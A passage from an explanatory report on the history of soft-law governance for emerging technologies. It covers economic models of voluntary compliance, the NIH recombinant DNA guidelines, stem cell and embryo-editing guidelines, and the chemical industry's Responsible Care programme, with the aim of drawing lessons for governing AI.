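# What the track record of soft law for emerging technologies predicts for AI

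## What soft law is and how its success can be measured

Soft law consists of programmes that set substantive expectations for conduct but that governments do not directly enforce. Examples include a code of conduct that an industry association writes for its members and safety guidelines that a ministry publishes without penalties. Hard law consists of the statutes and regulations that courts and agencies can enforce.

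Soft law for new technologies goes back at least to 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering research. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators, nanotechnology firms, sellers of synthetic DNA and developers of automated vehicles have since worked under their own voluntary programmes. The companies that build the most capable AI models now make similar promises.

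The definition above follows *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. It covers more than self-regulation, because governments also write soft law. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* reports that the public sector created 36% of the 634 AI soft law programmes in one database.

### The main forms

Principles are the loosest form of soft law. One of the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, for example, is that if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. This describes a desirable outcome without assigning anyone a task or a deadline. Codes of conduct are closer to duties because they address a particular group. In *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, the lawyer Marco Pasqua gives the example of the code the G7 countries drew up for organisations developing advanced AI.

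Technical standards go into much more detail. A professional engineering society wrote the Wi-Fi standard, for example, and engineers can test a device against it. Certification adds a body that vouches for the result. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* explains that the Wi-Fi Alliance's logo means that a product has met the agreed specifications.

Participants in a reporting scheme provide information and may not have to do anything else. In a negotiated pledge, a firm or an industry promises certain measures, and the government usually gives something in return, such as an assurance that it will not impose mandatory standards. One programme can combine several of these forms, as when a pledge includes a duty to report.

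### The pacing problem

Governments turn to soft law mainly because technologies change faster than lawmakers can write rules for them, which lawyers call the pacing problem. As early as 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, wrote that technological change was "now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system."

Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott (2009) quote that line in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* and argue that the gap had been growing because technology was speeding up while Congress, overloaded and gridlocked, was slowing down. Agencies had to complete more analyses before they could issue a rule, and then had to worry that a court would overturn it. When law falls behind, new risks may go unrestricted, and old rules may cover too much, too little or nothing at all. Marchant thinks AI is even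 harder to regulate because it cuts across industries and agencies, and because governments fear losing ground to foreign competitors.

All this explains why law tends to arrive late, but it doesn't show that soft law arrives early. Brookings points out that standards can take years to write, citing the engineering society IEEE, which launched its AI ethics initiative in 2016 and planned to finish the resulting standards by the end of 2021. Law also doesn't have to be rigid. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends binding rules with scheduled reviews, so that regulators can update them as they learn.

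But hard law can take a very long time. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalled discussions 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. As of 2021, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology.

### Why a firm would comply

A firm that accepts a voluntary cost may be trying to avoid a larger one. Economists worked this out for pollution, and the standard model is that of Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. A regulator offers a firm an agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not pass a binding rule. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes on the subject, gives the resulting condition, which in its simplest form is:

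voluntary cost ≤ probability of regulation × cost of regulation

A hypothetical firm would have to spend $10 million to obey a new law, and it puts the chance of such a law at 30%, so its expected cost from regulation is $3 million. It will join a voluntary programme that costs $2 million but not one that costs $4 million. If an election then cuts the chance of a law to 10%, the expected cost falls to $1 million and the $2 million programme is no longer worth joining, although the technology is just as dangerous as before. The threat of a law also affects how much a regulator can ask for. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), which used an earlier version of the model, found that a higher chance of a law generally raises the amount of pollution control that the two sides agree on.

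Regulation is not the only thing on a firm's mind. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, adds reputation, liability and subsidies. Rearranged, with simpler letters, the fuller condition is:

V ≤ rM + S + G + (1 − r)(p − q)L

V and M are the voluntary and mandatory costs, r is the probability of regulation and S is any subsidy. G is the extra revenue and goodwill that the firm expects from volunteering. L is what an accident would cost the firm, and the precautions lower its probability from p to q. The liability term is multiplied by (1 − r) because, if a law is coming, the firm will end up taking the same precautions whether or not it volunteers.

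Suppose the earlier firm, which faces a 30% chance of a $10 million law, would gain $500,000 of goodwill by volunteering and receive no subsidy. Suppose also that an accident would cost it $50 million and that the precautions cut the chance of one from 4% to 2%. Liability then adds 0.7 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $700,000. Goodwill and liability together raise the most the firm will pay from $3 million to $4.2 million, so the $4 million programme it refused before becomes worth joining.

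The size of G depends on what customers can see. Segerson distinguishes goods whose safety buyers can judge, before purchase or through experience, from "credence goods," whose safety they cannot judge even after repeated use. Buyers of credence goods don't reward precautions they can't detect. The market incentive is also weak where the harm falls on third parties, as it does with most pollution. Many of the worst risks of new technologies also fall on third parties. The victims of an engineered pathogen, for example, may never have bought anything from the laboratory that made it.

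Gatekeepers can fill some of that gap. These are bodies that a firm or researcher needs to work with and that can refuse those who do not comply. Marchant's list includes insurers, research funders, journals and business partners. If a customer worth $6 million a year in profit buys only from certified suppliers, a $4 million programme pays for itself even if there is no chance of regulation.

Ordinary law can also give voluntary promises some force. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it, because that may be a deceptive business practice. In an injury lawsuit, failure to follow a recognised standard can count as evidence of carelessness. Both make it legally riskier to break a promise, but they may also encourage firms to promise less or to make vaguer promises.

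A firm decides separately whether to join a voluntary agreement and whether to comply with it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes, realistically, that a regulator can punish a broken promise only by asking for legislation, which takes time. Suppose keeping the promise costs $2 million now, and breaking it would bring a law costing the firm $3 million some years later. A firm that values a future dollar at 80 cents today counts the law as a $2.4 million cost, so it complies. If it values a future dollar at only 60 cents, the law counts as $1.8 million and the firm breaks the promise. It may still sign the agreement, because signing postpones the law.

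### Free riding and adverse selection

The discussion so far has considered only one firm. When a whole industry faces a threat, every firm benefits if the industry averts it, including firms that free ride by doing nothing.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms, each emitting 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants a total of 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms do not get there voluntarily. If only one firm takes part, it has to make the whole reduction itself. The profits, with firm A's first, are:

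| | B takes part | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| **A stays out** | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

Firm A does better by staying out if it expects firm B to take part ($100 against $96), but better by taking part if it expects B to stay out ($84 against $64). In the stable result, one firm does all the work and the other does none. The target is still met, so a voluntary programme can succeed despite free riding.

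The example is less reassuring when Dawson and Segerson tighten the target to 12 units. The lone participant then earns $36, no more than it would under the tax, and a third stable outcome appears in which neither firm takes part. Demanding programmes are therefore more fragile than easy ones. The example also assumes that pollution adds up across firms, so one firm can cut more to make up for another. Many safety risks can't be offset this way. A company that screens its orders for dangerous DNA twice as carefully doesn't reduce the risk from orders that its competitor ships unscreened.

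Communication may help voluntary approaches work. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) found in laboratory experiments that the opportunity to communicate and the severity of the threatened tax were both critical to the outcome.

Adverse selection is a problem with who joins a programme. Firms with poor reputations gain the most from a programme's good reputation. If nobody checks the members or expels the bad ones, poor performers can join and benefit from the reputation of the rest. The better firms then gain less from belonging, and some may leave.

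The opposite also happens. According to SRCC's notes, the best performers are often the most likely to join. A programme may then recruit firms that already meet its terms, and so change very little. A membership list cannot show which of the two has occurred without information on how members behaved before joining.

### Compliance, credibility and hardening

Three outcomes matter in judging a soft-law programme. Compliance is the share of their commitments that participating firms carry out. Credibility is whether outsiders have reason to believe the firms keep those commitments. Hardening occurs when a voluntary norm becomes enforceable, for example through a statute, regulation, funding condition or contract term.

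Compliance means little without participation, the share of the relevant firms or activity that signs up. Multiplying the two gives the real coverage:

coverage = participation × compliance

Suppose firms with 30% of an industry's activity join a programme and keep every promise, so coverage is 30%. In another industry, firms with 90% of the activity join a programme but carry out only half of their duties, so coverage is 45%. The first programme's organisers can truthfully announce full compliance, while the second programme looks like a failure even though its coverage is 1.5 times as high.

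The remaining risk can be larger than the coverage figure implies. Suppose the non-members' activity in the first industry was twice as dangerous as the members', so that members accounted for 30 units of risk and non-members for 140. Even if every member complied and the promised measures removed all the risk from their activity, 140 of the original 170 units, or 82%, would remain.

Credibility is separate from compliance, because a firm may keep its promises but be unable to prove it, or break them for years without anyone noticing. Marchant considers reassuring the public an important secondary function of regulation, and one that soft law generally performs less well. Official backing does not guarantee trust either. Marchant and colleagues recall that the British government assured the public that "mad cow" disease could not spread to people, and that regulators' credibility suffered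 lasting damage when people began to die of it. Outside verification gives outsiders good grounds for belief, because someone other than the firm checks its claims and has access to evidence that is not public.

### Why the outcomes are hard to measure

Measuring participation requires knowing how many organizations could have taken part, and often that number is unknown. When the US Environmental Protection Agency invited firms to report on their nanomaterials, for example, it had no complete list of the firms that made them. A count of participants is hard to interpret if the total could be 50 or 500.

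Compliance figures usually come from the firms themselves, which hold the records and have a stake in what the figures show. Vague, general language also makes compliance hard to measure, as Marchant notes. An auditor can check whether a company ran a particular test before a product launch, but not whether it "acted responsibly."

Even good compliance data would not show that a programme changed anything, because they do not record what the firms would have done without it. If the whole industry joins, there is no comparison group. If only some firms join, they probably already differed from the rest, so a safer record among members may have nothing to do with the programme. Comparing how much each group changed after the programme began is better than comparing their records at one moment, but it can still mislead if firms that were already improving were more likely to join.

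The threat of regulation also complicates comparisons between members of a voluntary programme and non-members, because it can push both groups to improve. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a study of US environmental policy, found that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Someone who looked only at members could easily have credited the programme with reductions that the threat had caused.

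Hardening is easier to observe, since statutes and contracts are written down, but it can be read as a sign of either failure or success. In Segerson's account, a government must be ready to impose binding rules when voluntary ones fail, so a new law is a sign of failure. Marchant says soft law is sometimes a transitional phase, in which legislators learn what to write from experience with voluntary rules. Pasqua sees this in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and traces its transparency and accountability requirements to voluntary ethics guidelines from 2019.

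The absence of a law is just as ambiguous. Firms may have behaved well enough to make one unnecessary, or their promises may have delayed one. The best evidence for telling these cases apart is usually how well firms complied before legislators acted and how much of the voluntary text ended up in the law.

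## Research guidelines for recombinant DNA, stem cells and embryo editing

The guidelines for recombinant DNA research became binding unusually fast. Scientists asked for them in 1974, and by 1976 US researchers had to follow them to keep their grants from the main government funder. The same scientific community later produced guidelines for stem cells and for editing human embryos, but no single dominant funder could enforce them.

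Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. They cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, insert a gene from another species and put the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the new gene each time it divides. Researchers developed the technique in the early 1970s and soon used it to make human insulin in bacteria. But the usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, so some biologists worried that an experiment could accidentally spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes.

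### From a voluntary pause to the NIH Guidelines

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated," and scientists faced no penalty for ignoring the request. But the letter's eleven signatories included some of the people best able to do the experiments, such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered gene splicing in bacteria.

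The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting. About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four risk levels and said that a few should still wait, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They wanted the precautions to be strictest at first and to change as researchers learned more.

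An NIH advisory committee met as soon as the conference ended and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded research, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission. In June 1976 NIH issued its own Guidelines, which the abstract of the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to regulations because scientists accepted them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily.

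### How the Guidelines worked

A researcher began by looking up the planned experiment. The Guidelines prohibited some experiments and gave each of the others two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describe the levels:

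| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain procedures |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, airlocks, and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain unlikely to colonise the human gut |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
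| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers had also tested by feeding it to animals |

The second scale was the main new idea to come out of Asilomar. Cabinets and airlocks can fail if someone is careless, but a bacterium that needs nutrients found only in the laboratory will probably die if it escapes.

The researcher then needed approval from the university's biosafety committee. From 1978, each committee had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Some experiments also needed NIH's approval, and researchers could use only combinations of bacteria and plasmids that the NIH director had certified.

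NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. The 1976 Guidelines bound only research that NIH paid for, but other federal agencies soon adopted them. By 1982, when the Departmental Appeals Board ruled on a grant dispute in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340*, the Guidelines applied to all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support. A professor there could not avoid them by finding a private donor, because the university's standing with NIH was at stake. US agencies later tried imposing funding conditions on laboratories that buy synthetic DNA.

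### How well researchers complied

Cook-Deegan found no known violation of the 1974 pause and two known violations of the Guidelines.

The first took place at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in early 1977. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, cloned the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH's advisory committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. He had apparently not understood the difference. After the head of the laboratory spoke to NIH, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe. The public found out six months later from a reporter at *Science*. A lawsuit over the resulting patent later revealed facts that neither UCSF nor NIH had found in their own investigations.

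The second violation was deliberate. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), put recombinant DNA into two patients with a severe blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. UCLA's committee on human research had been considering a related proposal for a year. The Israeli committee had approved a procedure that did not use recombinant DNA, and Cline changed it without telling the committee.

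NIH withheld $162,283 in further funding for one of Cline's grants, required advance approval of future experiments and arranged for reviewers of his later applications to see its report on the case. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld the decision to withhold the money. Cline also resigned as a department head and lost other grants. The experiments took place abroad and mostly without federal money, but NIH could still penalize Cline seriously because his career depended on future grants. The prospect of that penalty had not prevented the experiments.

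A third case turned out not to be a violation. Charles Thomas of Harvard had called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary," and an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. NIH suspended the relevant grants for five months. Investigators concluded that the problem was the paperwork, and none of the laboratory's researchers they interviewed reported breaking the rules. The Guidelines therefore seem to have constrained even a scientist who thought them pointless.

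Only two violations came to light among the thousands of laboratories using the technique. This suggests very good compliance, but other violations may have gone undetected. NIH's recombinant DNA office described itself as "desperately understaffed," and university committees were responsible for routine checks. It took a journalist to expose the UCSF case and an environmental group to notice Harvard's missing agreement.

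The rules also became easier to follow. Experts at a 1977 workshop agreed that the K-12 strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used that strain. NIH relaxed the requirements for many of these studies in January 1980 and exempted research with K-12 in July 1981. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the rules more often if they had been more burdensome or less flexible. The record is good evidence that researchers will accept a temporary restriction that loosens as the evidence improves. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a permanent one that kept them from valuable results.

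Even after most of the fear had passed, NIH's advisers were unwilling to rely on professional goodwill. In 1981 Asilomar organiser David Baltimore and another scientist proposed making the Guidelines a voluntary code without penalties. The advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The system still operates today. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) requires the head of a laboratory to report violations, spills and accidents to the university's biosafety officer.

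### Companies and Congress

NIH had no grants to withhold from most companies, and the 1976 Guidelines did not mention the private sector. In January 1980 NIH added a voluntary scheme for companies. They could register their experiments, ask NIH to certify new combinations of bacteria and plasmids, and have NIH check that their biosafety committees met the requirements. NIH also set out how it would protect trade secrets that companies submitted.

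By 1983, Talbot reports, 51 companies had registered their committees, and firms had asked NIH to approve large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Johnson wrote that most industries had decided to comply. Neither author gives the number of companies using the technique, so the participation rate is unknown, and registering a committee does not prove that a laboratory was safe. According to the National Library of Medicine's history of the controversy, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the Guidelines, but Talbot and Johnson, who wrote at the time, both describe industry's compliance as voluntary.

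A binding law for industry had looked likely. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended one, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. Some members wanted to halt the research until the government had assessed the risks, and others wanted to license laboratories. One major bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. Members could not agree on penalties, how far to trust scientists or whether to leave the matter to local governments. Meanwhile, researchers kept finding less danger than they had feared, which weakened the case for a law.

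This case fits poorly with the simple model in which firms volunteer to avoid a law. The two main bills had failed before NIH opened its scheme to companies, so fear of Congress probably doesn't explain why 51 companies registered. A modest new bill, which would have required laboratories outside the Guidelines to notify the government of their work, appeared in the same month as the scheme and also failed. Companies had other reasons to cooperate. They needed the FDA's permission to sell new drugs, and in December 1978 the FDA had announced plans for its own recombinant DNA rules. Some also faced binding rules from the towns where they worked.

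### Cambridge writes the Guidelines into law

On the evening NIH announced the Guidelines in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. The city council then called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the risks. The board included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating oil business. None of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started, and they heard more than 75 hours of testimony.

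The board recommended that the research continue under the NIH Guidelines with some additions. These included a permanent city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, as Aidinoff and Kaiser describe in *We've Been Here Before*. The council unanimously passed the resulting ordinance in February 1977. Princeton, Amherst, Berkeley and several other towns also made the Guidelines mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland. The Guidelines were therefore a funding condition for universities, a voluntary standard for most companies and binding law in a few places.

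Cambridge later became a major centre of biotechnology. Aidinoff and Kaiser give the ordinance some of the credit because the public debate built trust and gave laboratories clear rules. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted biotechnology firms anyway, so it is uncertain whether the ordinance helped, but its strict rules evidently didn't drive the industry away.

### Did Asilomar ask too narrow a question?

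Critics often object that the scientists at Asilomar were protecting themselves, because by acting first they could keep lawmakers out and define the problem as one that only scientists could solve. Almost everyone at the meeting worked in the life sciences, and their statement discussed how to prevent organisms from escaping but not whether anyone should alter human genes or use the technique to make weapons. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff also objected to NIH's role, because the agency would be regulating research that it mostly funded itself.

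Some later events support the objection. In June 1980 the leaders of three major US religious organisations complained to President Carter that no government body was dealing with the ethical questions raised by genetic engineering. Cline treated the two patients the following month. Cook-Deegan considers the Guidelines of that time poorly suited to experiments on people.

The defence is that experiments could answer questions about containment. Scientists who disagreed about the danger of K-12 could test it, and NIH could relax the rules in light of the results. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with research on human fetuses, where the dispute was about moral status and Congress was still fighting over it more than 20 years later. The process also became broader. NIH's advisory committee began with 14 scientists, and by the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise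 in areas such as law, ethics or public health. It met in public, and in the 1980s it began reviewing gene therapy. By the end of 1996 it had considered 149 proposals.

This is a good defence of the Guidelines but a weaker one of Asilomar, because much of the broadening came from outside pressure. The secretary of health, Joseph Califano, asked for more lay members in 1978. Fredrickson agreed with reservations and only later decided that the new members had helped to calm the politics. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* goes further and treats the scientists' self-policing as a small part of a larger public negotiation. But the scientists supplied the technical core, and Cambridge's citizens largely kept it.

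### Stem cells and the power of journals

Stem cells can develop into other types of cell, and research on those from human embryos raises ethical as well as medical questions. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, publishes the best-known guidelines. The society can't fine anyone or cut off a grant, and much of the pressure to comply comes from journals. Marchant explained in the Carnegie Council essay that scientists who want to publish in a top journal must show that they followed the agreed standards. Scientists need publications to get jobs and funding, so they have a reason to obtain the proper approvals even if the government never inspects their work. Funders can ask for the same proof before they pay for the research.

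Marchant calls this a powerful incentive but gives no figures for how many papers journals have turned away or how many laboratories have changed their practices. The evidence is therefore much thinner than for recombinant DNA. Editors also usually see a study after it is finished, so refusing to publish it can't undo the work. And some people who use stem cells, such as the owners of clinics that sell unproven treatments directly to patients, have no interest in publishing.

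The International Society for Stem Cell Research has continued to revise its guidelines as the science changes. In 2021 it dropped its blanket ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and left such work to national law and specialised review. In 2025 it tightened the oversight of embryo-like structures made from stem cells. It still prohibits starting a pregnancy with a genome-edited embryo.

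### Heritable embryo editing

Editing an embryo's genes can change every cell in the resulting child, who may pass the changes on. Newer editing tools made this practical in the 2010s, and in December 2015 scientists from several countries met in Washington to discuss it. Baltimore chaired the organising committee, and Paul Berg, the lead author of the 1974 letter, was a member. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research but called it "irresponsible" to use edited embryos to produce children unless researchers had resolved the safety problems, society had reached a broad consensus that the use was appropriate, and regulators oversaw it.

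The statement was clear, and Britain's Royal Society and the national academies of the United States and China had convened the meeting. But the organisers could not monitor laboratories or punish anyone. In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls, targeting the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

He Jiankui was about to speak at the second summit in Hong Kong. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that the organisers had invited him without knowing about the experiment. Baltimore told the audience that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

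Chinese investigators reported in early 2019 that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, avoided supervision and forged an ethics approval. No public funder could therefore have stopped the project by refusing a grant, and a journal could only have rejected the paper after the girls were born. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law to make implanting an edited human embryo a crime, punishable since March 2021 by up to seven years in prison.

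He Jiankui and Cline each avoided a review that would probably have gone against him, and no guideline prevented either experiment. NIH could punish Cline through its ordinary powers over grants, and every other US researcher who depended on NIH could see the result. In He Jiankui's case, punishment required a criminal court, and a new law was needed to deter others.

The 2015 statement was still of some use. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write that it let the organisers judge the experiment against an agreed standard within days. They also knew of no further attempts to produce edited children, though they were reluctant to credit the summit statements for that. The prison sentence and the poor quality of He's results are at least as likely to have deterred others.

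Funding conditions are an especially weak tool in this field because many governments won't pay for the research. The United States has restricted federal money for embryo research for most of the time since the 1970s. Cook-Deegan quotes a 1988 finding by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that the block on funding in vitro fertilisation research had removed the government's most direct means of influencing it. The work continued in private clinics, which had no federal grants to lose. By contrast, NIH was able to control recombinant DNA research because it paid for most of it.

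Private investors have since become interested in embryo editing. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Later that year a US start-up, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe, and said it would not proceed to pregnancies unless the research supported doing so. A company funded this way does not need public grants, and it can reach paying customers without a journal's approval. The firmer obstacle in the United States is a budget provision that prevents the FDA from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress first passed it in 2015 and has repeatedly renewed it.

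## Industry-run safety programmes in chemicals and nuclear power

Chemical manufacturing and nuclear power were established industries when their companies set up safety programmes, but their experience is relevant to newer technologies. US law requires large chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members over many years. These comparisons provide the best available statistics on whether self-regulation works. The nuclear industry's programme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is the most cited example of success, and some people now propose a version of it for AI. Neither industry depended on research grants, so no funder could enforce the rules as NIH had done for recombinant DNA.

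### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to repair its reputation.

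In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US chemical industry's main trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count 45 countries whose chemical industries had adopted a version of the programme by 2000.

Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations and emergencies, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of chemicals by suppliers and customers. They set out what companies had to organise without specifying the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy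 this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Companies also assessed their own progress, and each sent the association an annual report signed by its chief executive. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that members at first had no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and that only a consultant who added up the results knew how any individual member was doing. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of slow members to a committee of its board. Some companies reportedly left the association under the pressure.

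The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can punish one another. Trade associations also depend on their members' fees, and a company that dislikes the rules can leave. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, found similar collective action problems in a study of Responsible Care for an Australian research council.

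### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, the US Environmental Protection Agency's record of emissions from individual plants. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. Most were large, and members owned about a third of the plants.

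King and Lenox adjusted each firm's emissions for toxicity and plant size, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others and large plants naturally emit more. They gave more weight to chemicals for which the law treats smaller spills as emergencies. A pound of a substance with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

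When the programme began, its members polluted more than comparable firms, as adverse selection predicts. The figures can't show why the firms joined. Some may have wanted cover for a poor record, and others advice on improving it.

Members then improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the simpler statistical models, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in models that controlled for fixed differences between firms, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme did harm. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Without a comparison group, observers could easily have credited Responsible Care with that fall.

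After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led activists and others to focus on non-members. If so, Responsible Care did some good by prompting non-members to improve, but that improvement makes the programme look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

The study's biggest weakness is that firms chose whether to join. Firms that found pollution unusually hard to cut might have joined to get help, and they would have improved slowly even without joining. The models that controlled for fixed differences between firms address part of this problem, but they rely on the small number of firms that joined or left during the period.

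Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do part of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can compare such plants with similar plants whose owners did not join. This doesn't work for firms with only one plant, so for the full sample the economists used other predictors, such as whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

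In a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. One possible explanation, which King and Lenox had already raised, is that membership works like insurance. A company that can point to its good standing in a respected programme faces less pressure from activists and courts, so it may make less effort.

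The size of the effect is uncertain. The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no average reduction, and only some of its models showed an increase, of 7–9%. The method also assumes that events in New Jersey affect pollution in Louisiana only through a company's decision to join Responsible Care. If Dow responded to the pressure by moving dirty production to Louisiana, for instance, the estimate would be too high. Still, the two studies dealt with self-selection in different ways, and neither found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

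### A better result for accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented about three such accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

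This estimate depends heavily on the model. Member plants had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, more than the 1.12 at non-member plants. The reduction appears only because the model estimates that member plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the non-member rate. The result was only weakly significant, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the economists matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

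There is still good reason to expect Responsible Care to affect accidents and pollution differently. An explosion destroys the company's own property, injures its workers and raises its insurance costs. Managers can often make one less likely by paying more attention to safety, which Responsible Care encouraged by having plants audit themselves and chief executives sign the reports. Cutting emissions usually requires new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Segerson's model of why firms volunteer accounts for this difference through its liability term. Responsible Care seems to have worked best where companies already had a financial reason to do what it asked.

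### Programmes that expelled members

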